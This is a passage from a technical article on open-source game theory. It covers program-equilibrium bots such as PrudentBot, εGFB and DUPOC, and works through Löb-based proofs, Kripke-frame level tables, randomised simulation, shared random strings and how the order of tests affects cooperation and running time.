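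Critch's proof uses this extra room. It defines p[k] as the statement that A_m and B_n cooperate for all m and n above k. Applying a proof of p[k] to two particular programs requires writing out m and n, which takes characters in proportion to their number of digits. A_m has room for the digits of m because m is much larger than its own number of digits. It has room for the digits of n because B_n's text contains n, and G gives A_m extra characters for every character of that text. The same holds for B_n with the roles exchanged, so a short proof of p[k] makes p[k] true, as the bounded theorem requires.

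"Large enough k" means only that a threshold exists, below which there is no guarantee either way. The threshold depends on the proof system, the programming language and the programs themselves, and the theorem doesn't give its value. Extra tests can raise the threshold. If they run before the proof search, the proof has to cover the program's execution of each one, which makes c larger.

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, doubted that the threshold would be usable. PA's axioms don't rule out non-standard models, which contain "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. Stevens worried that the threshold might be one of these, so that no real program could reach it. In the later wording by Critch and colleagues, there is an ordinary number k₂ for which PA proves p[k] for all k > k₂. This avoids the problem because the threshold is chosen outside PA, so non-standard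 models don't affect it.

Earlier results on bounded proofs were not quite enough for this purpose. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch explains that the logician Pavel Pudlák had already studied limited statements of consistency. But these programs often refer to the lengths of proofs about themselves, and most of Critch's work went into handling that.

### Working out a match level by level

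The Löb argument doesn't cover PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. One can work out how a program with extra tests fares against PrudentBot by filling in a table. This method treats proof searches as unlimited, as if each program had what *Modal combat*, an introduction on LessWrong, calls a halting oracle.

The rows of the table are levels, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. In each row, one works out whether each program cooperates, using these rules:

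- □X is true at level n if X is true at every level below n.
- At level 0 there are no lower levels, so □X is true whatever X is.
- For a search in PA+1, level 0 doesn't count. "PA+1 proves X" is true at level n if X is true at levels 1 to n − 1.

Eventually the values stop changing, and each program's final value is what it actually does. Logicians call such a structure of levels a Kripke frame. PA proves a statement about these programs exactly when the statement is true at every level. Level 0 represents the imaginary case in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. PA's proofs have to cover this case because PA can't prove its own consistency, while PA+1 excludes it by assuming that PA is consistent.

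The values must settle because each box can change only once, from true to false. *Modal Combat for arbitrary games* explains that if □X is false at some level, X is false at a lower level, and that lower level still counts at every later one, so □X stays false. Once no box changes from one level to the next, including boxes inside other boxes, nothing will change later. Barasz and colleagues checked their results with a program that computes such matches, and it was fast enough for all the examples in their paper. However, *A primer on provability logic* notes that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, which suggests that long formulas could take a very long time.

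Take R, a version of P with only the copy and proof clauses:

```
R(opponent):
    if opponent's text = R's text:
        return C
    if PA proves "opponent(R) = C":
        return C
    return D
```

Barasz and colleagues developed the method for "modal agents", programs that decide only by what they can prove about behaviour. They show that a program with a copy test is not a modal agent, since it can treat two programs differently even if they behave identically. The method still works for R if each opponent is handled separately. The result of the text comparison is then a fixed fact that PA can prove, so it has the same value at every level. The comparison fails against PrudentBot and DefectBot, so only the proof clause remains.

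| Level | R against DefectBot | R against PrudentBot | PrudentBot against R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C |
| 1 | D | C | C |
| 2 | D | C | C |
| Settles on | D | C | C |

The entries come about as follows:

1. At level 0, every search succeeds, so everyone who relies on searches cooperates. R cooperates even with DefectBot.
2. At level 1, R looks at what DefectBot did at level 0. DefectBot defected, so R defects against it. PrudentBot cooperated with R at level 0, so R cooperates with PrudentBot.
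3. PrudentBot's first condition holds at level 1, because R cooperated with it at level 0. Its second condition uses PA+1, which ignores level 0, so nothing counts against R yet. PrudentBot cooperates.
4. At level 2, PrudentBot also looks at how R treated DefectBot at level 1. R defected, as PrudentBot requires, so cooperation continues and nothing changes after that.

Both programs are unexploitable and earn 3, so R and PrudentBot are in equilibrium. *Modal Combat for arbitrary games* gives FairBot and PrudentBot as an example of such a pair.

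The table also shows why PrudentBot needs PA+1. If its second search used PA, R's cooperation with DefectBot at level 0 would make that search fail from level 1 on. PrudentBot would then defect from level 1 on, R would defect from level 2 on, and both would earn 1. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a tutorial on LessWrong, originally presented the method without this point. In the comments, its author expresses surprise that a consistency assumption is necessary even to show that a FairBot defects against DefectBot.

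The same method shows that the Löb argument still works with extra tests. Suppose two programs each cooperate if they find a proof that the other cooperates. Both cooperate at level 0. If both cooperate at all levels below n, both searches succeed at level n, so both cooperate there too. An extra test can only turn a D into a C, and here there is no D to change. However, a new C can make PrudentBot defect. If R also had DefectBot on a list of accepted programs, its column against DefectBot would be C at every level, and PrudentBot would defect against R.

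### Combining one proof test with another

A designer could also combine several proof tests. If Q is the statement that the opponent cooperates, a program could use □(not Q), or a proof about proofs such as □□Q, as well as □Q. The LessWrong post *Is there only one FairBot* asked whether □Q is the only rule of this kind that is unexploitable and cooperates with its own copy. The question concerns programs that consider how the opponent treats them but not how it treats third parties such as DefectBot.

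A commenter who worked on the problem with the AI model Claude answered that this is true at depth one, where no box appears inside another. A program can then use only □Q, □(not Q) and □(0 = 1), joined by "and", "or" and "not". One can recover the commenter's list by going through the four possible results of the searches:

- **PA proves neither Q nor its negation.** The program must defect. Some opponents defect although PA can't prove it, for example one that cooperates only if it finds a proof of 0 = 1.
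- **PA proves only that Q is false.** The program must defect, because the opponent does.
- **PA proves only Q.** The program may cooperate.
- **PA proves both.** This would make PA inconsistent, so it never happens, and the program may do anything.

The last two cases each leave a free choice, which gives four rules. The table shows how a program with each rule plays against a copy of itself.

| Cooperate if | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Settles on |
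|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | D | D | D | D |
| □(0 = 1) | C | D | D | D |
| □Q and not □(0 = 1) | D | D | D | D |
| □Q | C | C | C | C |

Only □Q cooperates with its own copy. The third rule is the program from the Löb argument above that first checks PA for a contradiction. It differs from □Q only in the case where PA is inconsistent, but that difference prevents cooperation. Two copies of it defect at level 0, so neither can prove at any later level that the other cooperates.

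At depth two, the commenter found another rule that qualifies: cooperate if □□Q, that is, if PA proves that PA proves Q. Call this program X. It is unexploitable because, if PA proves only true statements, a proof of "PA proves Q" means that PA does prove Q, and then Q is true. It cooperates with its own copy by Löb's theorem. It is also at least as permissive as □Q, because PA can verify any given proof, so □Q implies □□Q. But PrudentBot defects against it:

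| Level | X against DefectBot | X against PrudentBot | PrudentBot against X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C |
| 1 | C | C | C |
| 2 | D | C | D |
| 3 | D | C | D |
| 4 | D | D | D |

X takes one level longer than R to stop cooperating with DefectBot. PrudentBot ignores level 0 but not level 1, so from level 2 on it treats X as a program that may cooperate with DefectBot. X does defect against DefectBot, but PA+1 can't prove it. The LessWrong user transhumanist atom understander pointed out that X is unexploitable, but that anyone who can't prove that X defects against DefectBot can't prove that X is unexploitable either.

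This matters for a program that cooperates if any test passes. Suppose R's designer adds □□Q as an extra test. Since □Q implies □□Q, the new rule "□Q or □□Q" is equivalent to □□Q, so R now behaves like X. The test is sound, and for any fixed statement Q it passes exactly when □Q passes, provided PA proves only true statements. Yet adding it turns mutual cooperation with PrudentBot into mutual defection, and both players earn 1 instead of 3. PrudentBot could accept X if it used PA+2, which also assumes that PA+1 is consistent and therefore ignores level 1. For this reason, Barasz and colleagues recommend a stronger system for PrudentBot's second search. The stronger system lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs and is just as safe, because PrudentBot still requires a proof that the opponent cooperates.

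### Searching in several proof systems

Players who write their programs independently may choose different proof systems and still cooperate. Suppose player 1's program uses PA and player 2's uses PA+1. Every proof in PA is also a proof in PA+1, so a PA proof that player 1's program cooperates is enough to make player 2's program cooperate. Line 1 of the Löb argument still holds, and both cooperate. In general, according to Barasz and colleagues, both systems must contain a common system in which Löb's theorem works and which can prove that its own proofs are enough for both programs. The two systems can still contradict each other, as PA+1 and PA plus "PA is inconsistent" do in the earlier example.

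A combined program could search in both PA and PA+1 and accept a proof from either. PA+1 proves everything that PA proves, so the result is the same as searching only in PA+1. The stronger search can recognise opponents that PA misses. One is V, the program that cooperates if □Q holds and PA proves no contradiction. V defects at level 0, which stops a search in PA, but a search in PA+1 ignores that level. The following outcomes come from the same kind of table as above:

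| Opponent | R with PA only | R with PA and PA+1 |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot, using PA | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| V | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| PrudentBot, second search in PA+1 | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| PrudentBot, second search in PA+2 | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

So the extra search gains cooperation with V but loses it with the standard PrudentBot. The loss has the same cause as with □□Q, since R with PA+1 also cooperates with DefectBot at levels 0 and 1. *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a LessWrong post, warns that cooperation based on Löb's theorem can depend heavily on the strength of the proof systems, and that the choice between two systems a player trusts can "make or break cooperation". This choice makes no difference between FairBots, but the table shows that it can when one program is a PrudentBot.

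Searches in still stronger systems achieve cooperation with more opponents like V, but never all of them. Barasz and colleagues define a series of programs called WaitFairBot, of which V is the first. Each later one defects for one more level before it can cooperate. A search in PA+2 achieves cooperation with the second, a search in PA+3 with the third, and so on. Barasz and colleagues report that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with any WaitFairBot beyond some point in the series.

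The losses may be less severe when searches are limited. R stops after a finite number of steps, so a PrudentBot with a far larger limit can prove that R defects against DefectBot by writing out R's entire failed search. Whether the two programs then cooperate depends on the exact limits. Barasz and colleagues hold that all their theorems carry over to limited programs with the right parameters. But in 2022 Critch and colleagues called it unclear whether existing results in logic are enough to show this for every modal agent.

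Accepting proofs from several systems also adds risk, because every system has to be reliable. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including "DefectBot cooperates with P". Once the limit is high enough to include such proofs, P cooperates with everyone, and DefectBot earns 4. Even a consistent system can fail if it has a false axiom, as with the opponent in the previous section whose search never ends. A designer must also keep the systems separate. If PA+1 is consistent, so is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", but a single search that uses the axioms of both would prove everything.

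A designer who doubts one of the systems can require a proof in each of them. The program is then unexploitable if at least one system proves only true statements. It still cooperates with its own copy and with DUPOC if all the systems contain PA, because a proof in PA is also a proof in every system. But it no longer cooperates with opponents such as V, whose cooperation only the stronger systems can prove.

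## Adding a simulation of the opponent

If an opponent's text differs from P's and P finds no proof that the opponent cooperates, P reaches its random and simulation clauses. A simulation shows only what the opponent does with one set of random numbers, so an opponent that randomises may act differently in the actual game.

### Why mutual simulation needs a random stop

A program S that only simulates its opponent q and returns the result, so that S(q) = q(S), never finishes against a copy of itself. Its rule doesn't determine an answer either, since "S(S) = S(S)" holds whether S(S) is C or D. Two copies of DUPOC face a similar circularity, but Löb's theorem shows that they both play C. No such theorem determines the result for S, so the designer has to supply a starting point.

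The random clause eventually ends the chain of simulations. Let N be the average number of simulations that one copy of εGFB sets off when it plays another. With probability ε it sets off none. Otherwise it runs one simulation, and the simulated copy sets off N more on average. So N = (1 − ε)(1 + N), which gives the average of (1 − ε)/ε mentioned earlier. The chance of at least n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.01, the average is 99, but about half of all runs involve fewer than 69 simulations and one in a hundred involves roughly 460 or more. Each player's program runs its own chain, so a whole match takes 198 simulations on average.

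Only one of the two programs needs a random clause. Oesterheld states the equilibrium result for two versions of εGFB with different values of ε, one of which may be 0. If one is 0, the chain of simulations can stop only at every second level, and the program with the clause needs 2(1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, or 198 for ε = 0.01.

A fixed limit on depth would also end the chain. A commenter on *A failed solution to open-source game theory* suggests giving each program an allowance of computation steps, part of which it can pass on to its simulations. But a program that can read its remaining allowance could defect when the allowance is full, which happens only in the actual game, and cooperate in every simulation. Cooper and colleagues point out the same weakness in any scheme with a known maximum depth. With a random stop, a simulated copy receives the same input and has the same chances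 of stopping as a copy in the actual game, so a program can't detect whether it is being simulated.

Filan told Oesterheld that the long chain was wasteful, because two copies of DUPOC don't take longer as some ε shrinks. Oesterheld agreed and suggested a compiler that recognises εGFB. Instead of running the nested calls, it could draw the depth of the chain at random. It could even skip that step and return C, since the last copy returns C and every other copy passes C on. Such a compiler would look for a few known patterns, as ordinary compilers do, and wouldn't need a general proof search.

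*A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes an attempt to avoid nested simulations by editing the opponent's code. Its program NiceProbeInspector replaces every call of the form "opponent(self)" with C, and cooperates if the edited code can no longer return D. εGFB passes because both of its branches now return C. But two copies of NiceProbeInspector defect against each other. Neither contains such a call, so the edit changes nothing and the analysis fails. The test is also unsound because it accepts BudgetBot, which defects in the actual game if its simulation takes longer than a second.

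### How often P may accept an unreliable opponent

An opponent that randomises can pass a simulation and still defect. If it cooperates half the time, it passes half of its simulations and independently defects in half of its actual games, so with a very small ε it exploits P in about a quarter of all matches. Simulation is therefore not a sound test for such opponents, and the equilibrium needs a different justification.

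The following condition doesn't come from a published paper, but it follows directly from the payoff table. Suppose q cooperates with probability p, and P, acting independently, cooperates with probability f(p). P's cooperation is worth 3 to q's player, and q's own defection is worth 1. On average, q's player therefore earns

3f(p) + 1 − p.

An opponent that always cooperates earns 3, provided that f(1) = 1. Cooperation is a best response if no other p earns more than 3, which means that for every p

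f(p) ≤ (2 + p)/3.

P may thus cooperate more often than its opponent, but by at most two thirds of the opponent's chance of defecting. P can cooperate with DefectBot up to 67 percent of the time without making defection profitable. If the opponent cooperates 90 percent of the time, P can cooperate at most 96.7 percent of the time, so a test that always accepted this opponent would break the equilibrium.

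Opponents that pass P's copy or proof clause have p = 1, and for all others f(p) = ε + (1 − ε)p, as before. This exceeds p by ε(1 − p), and the condition allows an excess of at most ⅔(1 − p). So ε can be at most 2/3, the same limit Oesterheld gives for εGFB. Two copies of P are therefore in equilibrium for every such ε, provided PA proves only true statements.

A designer can exceed this limit by accident. Suppose a program contains two clauses that each have their own random stop, with probabilities ε₁ and ε₂. The program cooperates if either stop applies, so its total probability of cooperating blindly is

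ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₁ε₂.

A designer who dislikes long chains might choose ε = 0.5, because a run then needs only one simulation on average. One such clause is safe, but two together cooperate blindly 75 percent of the time, which gives DefectBot at least 3.25. With two equal clauses, each ε can be at most about 0.42. At ε = 0.01, a program passes the limit only if it has 110 or more clauses. The designer can avoid the problem by flipping a single coin for all the clauses.

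### Simulating the opponent twice

A program with two simulation clauses also gives its opponent two chances to pass. Suppose P runs two simulations with independent random numbers and cooperates if either returns C. For opponents that make no random choices, the second simulation changes nothing. But an opponent that cooperates with probability p now fails only if it defects in both, so

f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)².

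This breaks the equilibrium. Let d = 1 − p be the opponent's chance of defecting. If we leave out blind cooperation, which would only help the opponent, the opponent's player earns 3 + d − 3d². This is more than 3 whenever d is between 0 and 1/3, and it is highest at d = 1/6, where the opponent's player earns about 3.08 and P's player earns about 2.53. The table compares the possible rules for this opponent, for which p = 5/6.

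| P cooperates if | How often P cooperates | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|
| one simulation returns C | 83.3% | 2.67 |
| either of two returns C | 97.2% | 3.08 |
| both of two return C | 69.4% | 2.25 |
| *highest safe rate* | 94.4% | 3.00 |

More simulations make P easier to exploit. If P runs three and cooperates if any of them succeeds, an opponent that defects a third of the time earns 3.22. With ten simulations, the best deviation is to defect about 69 percent of the time, which earns 3.62.

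Requiring both simulations to return C is safe. Without blind cooperation, f(p) is p², which is never more than p. If a random clause is added, the limit on ε is still 2/3, because the best deviation is to defect every time.

Some games need this stricter rule. In a trust game by Cooper and colleagues, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it. Sending doubles it to $6, and player 2 then either returns $4 (fair) or keeps everything (greedy). Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program once and sends the money if the simulation is fair. A player 2 who is greedy with probability d earns 2 + 2d − 4d² dollars on average. At d = 1/4 this is $2.25, more than the $2 from always being fair. If two independent simulations must both be fair, the average is 2 − 6d² + 4d³, which is never above $2. Player 2's program can then be fair without looking at player 1's program, and the two programs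 are in equilibrium.

Against an opponent that also simulates, a program using the stricter rule may never halt. Suppose two programs with different texts both cooperate with probability ε and otherwise require two successful simulations. Each simulation then starts two more. Cooper and colleagues show that for ε below 1/2, such a process halts with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), which is about 1 percent for ε = 0.01. The rule that accepts either simulation avoids this problem if it runs them one after the other. When two such programs meet, the first simulation always returns C, so neither program runs the second. However, opponents can exploit this rule, unlike the stricter one.

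Both problems disappear if the simulations use the same random numbers. A randomising program takes its random string as an input, so P can choose the string for each simulation. Two simulations of q with the same string and the same other inputs return the same action. They both pass with probability p and both fail otherwise, so accepting either one gives f(p) = p again. P can also store the first result instead of running q a second time, so the calls don't multiply.

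However, reusing the string makes the stricter rule pointless, because if both simulations always agree, requiring both is the same as requiring one. In the trust game, player 2 could again profit by being greedy a quarter of the time.

### Several simulations that halt together

With three or more players, a program may have to simulate several opponents. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* notes that when a program simulates n opponents, each call leads to an average of n(1 − ε) more. With two opponents and a small ε, this is almost 2, so the calls multiply faster than they stop.

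Sometimes a program can pick one opponent at random and simulate only that one. Cooper and colleagues show that this works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma for ε up to 1/3. It fails in another of their games:

- Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 to every player including themselves, or defect and take 8 for themselves.
- Player 1 can do nothing, or punish player 2 or 3 by taking 3 from that player and giving it to the other.

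Suppose player 1's program simulates only player 2's program, and the simulated program defects. Player 2's program may have defected first, or it may be punishing a defection by player 3's program that it detected in its own simulation. If player 1 punishes the wrong player, the player who defected first gains another 3.

Cooper and colleagues solve this with a string of random numbers between 0 and 1 that all the programs receive. Each program proceeds as follows:

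1. It counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, it acts without simulating anyone.
3. Otherwise it runs every program, including itself, on the string with the first T numbers removed. It does the same with T − 1 numbers removed, and so on down to one.
4. It treats the results as the earlier rounds of a repeated game and chooses its action accordingly.

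Suppose ε = 0.1 and the string begins 0.42, 0.77, 0.31, 0.05. Then T is 3. The program first simulates all players on the string starting at 0.05, where they act immediately, then on the string starting at 0.31, where they can use one earlier round, and finally on the one starting at 0.77. The actual game is the fourth round. Every simulation has a smaller T than the program that runs it, so all of them halt.

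The first number must be removed from the string before each simulation. If two programs simulated each other on the full string, T would never fall and the chain of simulations would never end. Because the simulation uses the shortened string, a program can't determine exactly what its opponent will do in the actual game, even when they share a string.

The programs still halt if they use different values of ε, because even the smallest ε eventually makes every program stop. If they don't store their results, the number of simulations at least doubles with each extra round, and Cooper and colleagues show that the expected running time is infinite if at least two programs have an ε below 1/2. Storing results avoids this growth because most of the simulations are duplicates. With n players, only nT different ones can occur, which is 297 on average for three players and ε = 0.01.

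Because each program sees a full history, it can use any strategy for repeated games, such as grim trigger, which cooperates until someone defects and then punishes forever. By contrast, εGFB and its generalisations in Oesterheld's original paper can react only to an opponent's last action. With a shared string, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players. The programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach through a joint lottery over outcomes, as long as each player gets strictly more than the others could limit them to. The programs can also detect and punish a simulated program that uses random numbers outside the shared string.

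Filan objected that there are many public sources of random numbers and many ways to use them, so players would have to coordinate on one scheme. Oesterheld accepted that this was a disadvantage compared with the original εGFB.

Cooper and colleagues also describe how players could create the shared string themselves. Each player puts a random seed in their program, and the programs combine the seeds. No player can bias the result as long as another seed is truly random. A finite seed limits the number of rounds, which brings back the problem of a known maximum depth, though a long seed makes it hard to exploit. If two players submit P with their own seeds, their texts differ, so P's copy clause fails unless it ignores the seeds.

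### Simulation without a shared string

If there is no shared string, each program can use its own private string for all its simulations. Those simulations still halt together, but the simulated histories differ between programs, so two programs may reach different conclusions about whether a third defected.

The third program can exploit this by defecting if the number just after the one that stops the count is below some value q. This number is the same in all the simulations that a program runs, so it detects the defection with probability at most q, however many rounds it simulates. The others detect it independently.

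Cooper and colleagues turn this into a test for any proposed outcome. The other players first decide how they will respond to each possible deviation. The deviating player then chooses a deviation and a probability q, and deviates with probability q. Each of the others independently switches to the chosen response with the same probability. If the deviating player can gain no matter which responses the others choose, no equilibrium of these programs has the proposed payoffs. If the others have responses that make every deviation lower the deviating player's payoff by at least some fixed multiple of q, an equilibrium with those payoffs exists.

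Their example is a game between three pirates who have stolen 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. Up to two defectors can take 14 each, leaving everyone else with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9. Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4. The other two each notice with probability 3/4, but often only one of them does, and a single lawyer can't stop a defector. Pirate 1 earns 10.75 on average if the others respond with lawyers and about 10.66 if they respond by defecting. Both are more than 10, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium of these programs, though it is with a shared string.

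Private strings are enough for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these games, where it makes no difference whether the punishments happen at the same time. Their three-player game with punishments is of this kind, and cooperation is an equilibrium there for ε below 1/6. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is also of this kind, since a player gets 3 if the other cooperates plus 1 for defecting. That is why f(p) was enough to calculate the payoffs above, and the same formula would hold if the two programs' random choices were correlated.

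The pirates' problem also affects a wider class of programs. Cooper and colleagues call a program simulationist if its only use of the other programs is to run them on the submitted programs or on other simulationist programs. They show that each such program effectively has a random round number and sees only deviations in earlier rounds. With private strings, even these programs can't sustain full cooperation between the pirates if the rest still halt when one is replaced with another halting program. Simulation without a shared string therefore can't achieve everything in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, and exactly what it can achieve is still open.

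The copy test solves the pirates' problem. Suppose each pirate's program cooperates if all three texts are the same and otherwise hires a lawyer. A pirate who submits anything else gets 9. But adding a simulation as an alternative test would undo this, as the calculation above implies. If the programs also cooperated whenever a private simulation showed everyone cooperating, pirate 1 could submit the program that defects with probability 3/4. That program would fail the copy test, but the simulations would often miss the defection, and pirate 1 would again earn more than 10.

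### What a proof can show about a randomising opponent

Some opponents with random clauses can still pass P's proof clause, which requires cooperation for every random string. For example, two versions of P with different values of ε can pass each other's proof clauses. Each returns C before using any random numbers if it finds a proof that the other always cooperates. The Löb argument therefore works as before if the proof limits are large enough, and neither program reaches its random clause.

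P can also prove that εGFB cooperates with it. Oesterheld gives the argument for DUPOC, and it carries over to P:

1. From P's code, PA proves that if εGFB(P) = C has a proof, then P cooperates with εGFB.
2. If P cooperates with εGFB for every random string, then so does εGFB with P, since it either cooperates blindly or copies P.
3. Together these show that if εGFB(P) = C has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it has a proof.

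If k is large enough, P finds this proof and cooperates without running a simulation, and εGFB needs to run at most one simulation. If k is too small, the two programs simulate each other in a long chain, and every simulated copy of P repeats the failed proof search.

PA can handle the randomness because there are only two cases. If ε is 1/128, for example, εGFB can cooperate without simulating its opponent when its first seven random bits are all 0, and simulate it otherwise. Oesterheld proves statements about probabilities in a similar way. To show that εGFB defects against DefectBot with probability at least 127/128, it is enough to show that it defects for 127 of the 128 possible values of those bits.

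An opponent that cooperates 99 percent of the time can never pass P's proof clause, because it doesn't cooperate for every string. Relaxing the clause to accept a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least 0.99 would break the equilibrium, since an opponent that cooperates exactly 99 percent of the time would earn 3.01. In general, a threshold of θ lets the opponent gain 1 − θ. The condition on f(p) implies that P could safely respond to such a proof by cooperating with probability (2 + θ)/3, or about 99.7 percent for θ = 0.99.

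The clause also rejects some opponents that cooperate with probability 1. For example, a program that flips a coin until it gets heads and then cooperates never halts if every flip is tails, so no proof can show that it cooperates on every string. P's simulation clause accepts this program with probability 1. The designer could also safely accept a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability 1, but such proofs can be harder to find. Oesterheld mentions the proof that two copies of εGFB halt with probability 1 as a subtle case, and avoids needing it.

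Proofs have one advantage over simulations when there is no shared string, because two programs searching for a proof of the same statement up to the same length always get the same result, whatever their random numbers. Suppose each pirate's program cooperates if it proves that all three programs cooperate for every string, and otherwise hires a lawyer. By Löb's theorem, three copies of this program cooperate if the limit on proof length is large enough. If pirate 1 submits a program that sometimes defects, neither of the others can find the proof, so both hire lawyers and pirate 1 gets 9.

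## The order in which the tests run

P runs its copy clause first, then its proof, random and simulation clauses. A designer could arrange these four clauses in 24 ways. The simulation clause returns whatever the opponent does, so to move it earlier, the designer would have to rewrite it as "if the simulation returns C, return C" and add a last line that defects. Each clause would then either cooperate or pass control to the next line.

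If every clause halts, the order doesn't affect how often P cooperates with an opponent that treats all versions of P alike. P cooperates with any opponent that passes the copy or proof clause, wherever that clause comes in the order. Any other opponent cooperates with some probability x. P cooperates with it with probability ε + (1 − ε)x if the random clause runs first and x + (1 − x)ε if the simulation runs first, which are equal. The simulation would also accept every opponent that passes the copy or proof clause, since those opponents always cooperate with P.

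The copy and proof clauses are still useful, because a simulation can take a long time or never end. Opponents also read P's code and may react to the order. Even if they don't, two players who choose different orders have different texts, so each fails the other's copy clause. No published paper compares these orders, but the running times below follow from P's code.

### Tests that never finish

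Suppose two players use the order copy, simulation, proof, random, and their programs' texts differ by one space. The copy clause fails, so each program simulates the other, and each simulated program starts another simulation. No run reaches the proof or random clause. If simulation comes first, even two identical programs run forever. Oesterheld allows a rule that counts running forever as defection, and under that rule both players earn 1. The random clause therefore has to come before the simulation in at least one of the two programs.

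A proof search without a length limit causes the same trouble. DefectBot never cooperates, so P would search forever for a proof that it does and would never reach its own later clauses.

Cooper and colleagues give conditions under which their simulating programs halt against a program of a different kind. Among other things, that program must start only finitely many simulations, never simulate itself, and halt whenever its simulations halt. A designer can put a copy check or a limited proof search anywhere in such a program because both always halt, but an unlimited proof search violates the last condition.

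### The cost of a failed search

A successful proof search can stop early, but a failed one has to go through every string up to the limit. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10³⁴ strings of just 20 characters. A copy check makes at most one comparison for each character in a program's text.

The order of two tests determines how often P has to run both. Suppose test A takes time a and accepts a share p of opponents, while test B takes time b and accepts a share r. Running A first takes a + (1 − p)b on average, and running B first takes b + (1 − r)a. A should therefore go first if a/p is smaller than b/r. For example, if a copy check takes a microsecond, and a proof search takes a second and accepts half of all opponents, the copy check should go first as long as more than one opponent in two million is a copy.

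Simulation makes failed searches take much longer, because every simulated copy of P repeats the search. When two versions of P meet and find no proof, each player's program leads to (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average. Including the original run, the average is 1/ε searches, or 100 for ε = 0.01. If each search takes a second, a player's program runs for an average of 100 seconds before it cooperates.

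The designer can avoid this by moving the proof clause to the end. Two programs with the order copy, random, simulation, proof still go through the long chain, but every simulation returns C, so neither starts a search. The table shows the average number of searches and simulations in a whole match between two versions of P with different texts and ε = 0.01.

| Order after the copy clause | If k is large enough | If k is too small |
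|---|---|---|
| Both search first | 2 searches, no simulations | 200 searches, 198 simulations |
| One searches first, one simulates first | about 2 searches, 1 simulation | about 100 searches, 198 simulations |
| Both simulate first | no searches, 198 simulations | no searches, 198 simulations |

The second row works because only one program has to find a proof. If it finds one, it cooperates at once, and the other program's simulation shows this. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so the proof exists by Löb's theorem.

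Each time a program repeats a search, the statement and the limit are the same, so an interpreter that stores results, as Cooper and colleagues suggest for simulations, would run each search only once. P can't avoid the repetition by searching only in the actual game, because it can't tell the actual game from a simulation.

### Running the tests side by side

P could alternate between the tests, running one step of each at a time, and cooperate as soon as any test passes. A test that never ends then can't block the others, as it could if P had to finish each test before starting the next. If P runs n tests, it takes at most about n times as long as the fastest passing test would take alone.

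Suppose the opponent's code is too complicated for the proof search to succeed, a failed search takes 60 seconds, and a simulation takes 2. Searching first takes 62 seconds, while alternating between the two takes about 4. With a 10-second deadline, P would defect if it searched first and cooperate if it alternated. Filan recalled that the Manifold tournament disqualified programs that ran too long.

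When the deadline passes, P has to defect. If it cooperated, an opponent could waste time until the deadline and then defect. But a deadline can make two programs defect when they would otherwise have cooperated. Two versions of P that search first and find no proof each run out of time in about 55 percent of matches if a search takes one second and the deadline is 60 seconds. As a result, both players earn about 1.9 on average instead of 3.

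Alternating helps less in a long chain of simulations, because every simulated copy also divides its time. If P spends half its steps on the simulation, the simulated program spends half of those on its own simulation, and so on. If a search takes a second and everything else at each level takes a microsecond, the total time roughly doubles with each level until it reaches a second, after about 20 levels, and then grows by a second per level. A chain of 99 simulations then takes about 80 seconds, compared with 100 seconds if every program searches first and a ten-thousandth of a second if every program simulates first. An unequal split works better. If P spends only one step in every hundred on the search, the chain takes less than twice as long as it would without any search, though a proof takes 100 times as long to find.

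A deadline should be set in computation steps, because a deadline in seconds makes P's action depend on the speed of the computer. Duclaux and colleagues use an evaluator that runs programs on a given amount of "fuel", and once a program has returned an action, more fuel never changes that action. P keeps this property if its source code fixes the number of steps for each test, but not if P can read how much fuel remains and defects when little is left.

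### How the order affects opponents

A slow test can also cause an opponent to defect if that opponent has a time limit. BudgetBot, from the August 2026 post *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, gives its simulation one second. Suppose P starts with a proof search that takes two seconds. BudgetBot's simulation of P runs out of time during the search, so BudgetBot defects. P therefore finds no proof of cooperation, and its own simulation shows BudgetBot defecting. Both programs defect, except when P randomly cooperates.

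Now suppose P's order is copy, random, simulation, proof, and each level of simulation takes a millisecond. The two programs simulate each other until P's random clause stops the chain, usually well within a second. For ε = 0.01, BudgetBot runs out of time in fewer than 1 percent of matches, so moving one clause changes the outcome from almost certain defection to almost certain cooperation.

The post uses BudgetBot to show that a program designed to cooperate with cooperative opponents can still fail to recognise one. It argues that any program with limited resources can fail this way, whether it simulates its opponent or inspects its opponent's code.

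Opponents that search for proofs have a different problem, which Filan pointed out: a more complicated program is harder to prove things about. Each clause that P runs before it cooperates adds to the proof. However, a proof that P cooperates doesn't have to settle whether an earlier search succeeds. It only has to cover both cases, since P cooperates if the search succeeds and otherwise continues to the clause that accepts the opponent.

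A statement that depends on a search failing is much harder to prove. Duclaux and colleagues show this with AntiBot, a program that searches for a proof of length at most k that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

1. If AntiBot found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof would be false. So the search fails, and AntiBot defects.
2. Suppose a proof of length at most k could always establish that a search of length k had failed and what the program does as a result.
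3. Then AntiBot's defection would have a proof of that length, and AntiBot would have found it. This contradicts the first step.

A proof that a search failed can be longer than the search's own limit, so Duclaux and colleagues leave several matches open. In one of them, their program CupodTrollBot cooperates with DUPOC(k), but only after a search of length k fails. Nobody knows whether DUPOC(k) can prove within its own limit that CupodTrollBot cooperates, so DUPOC(k) may cooperate or defect.

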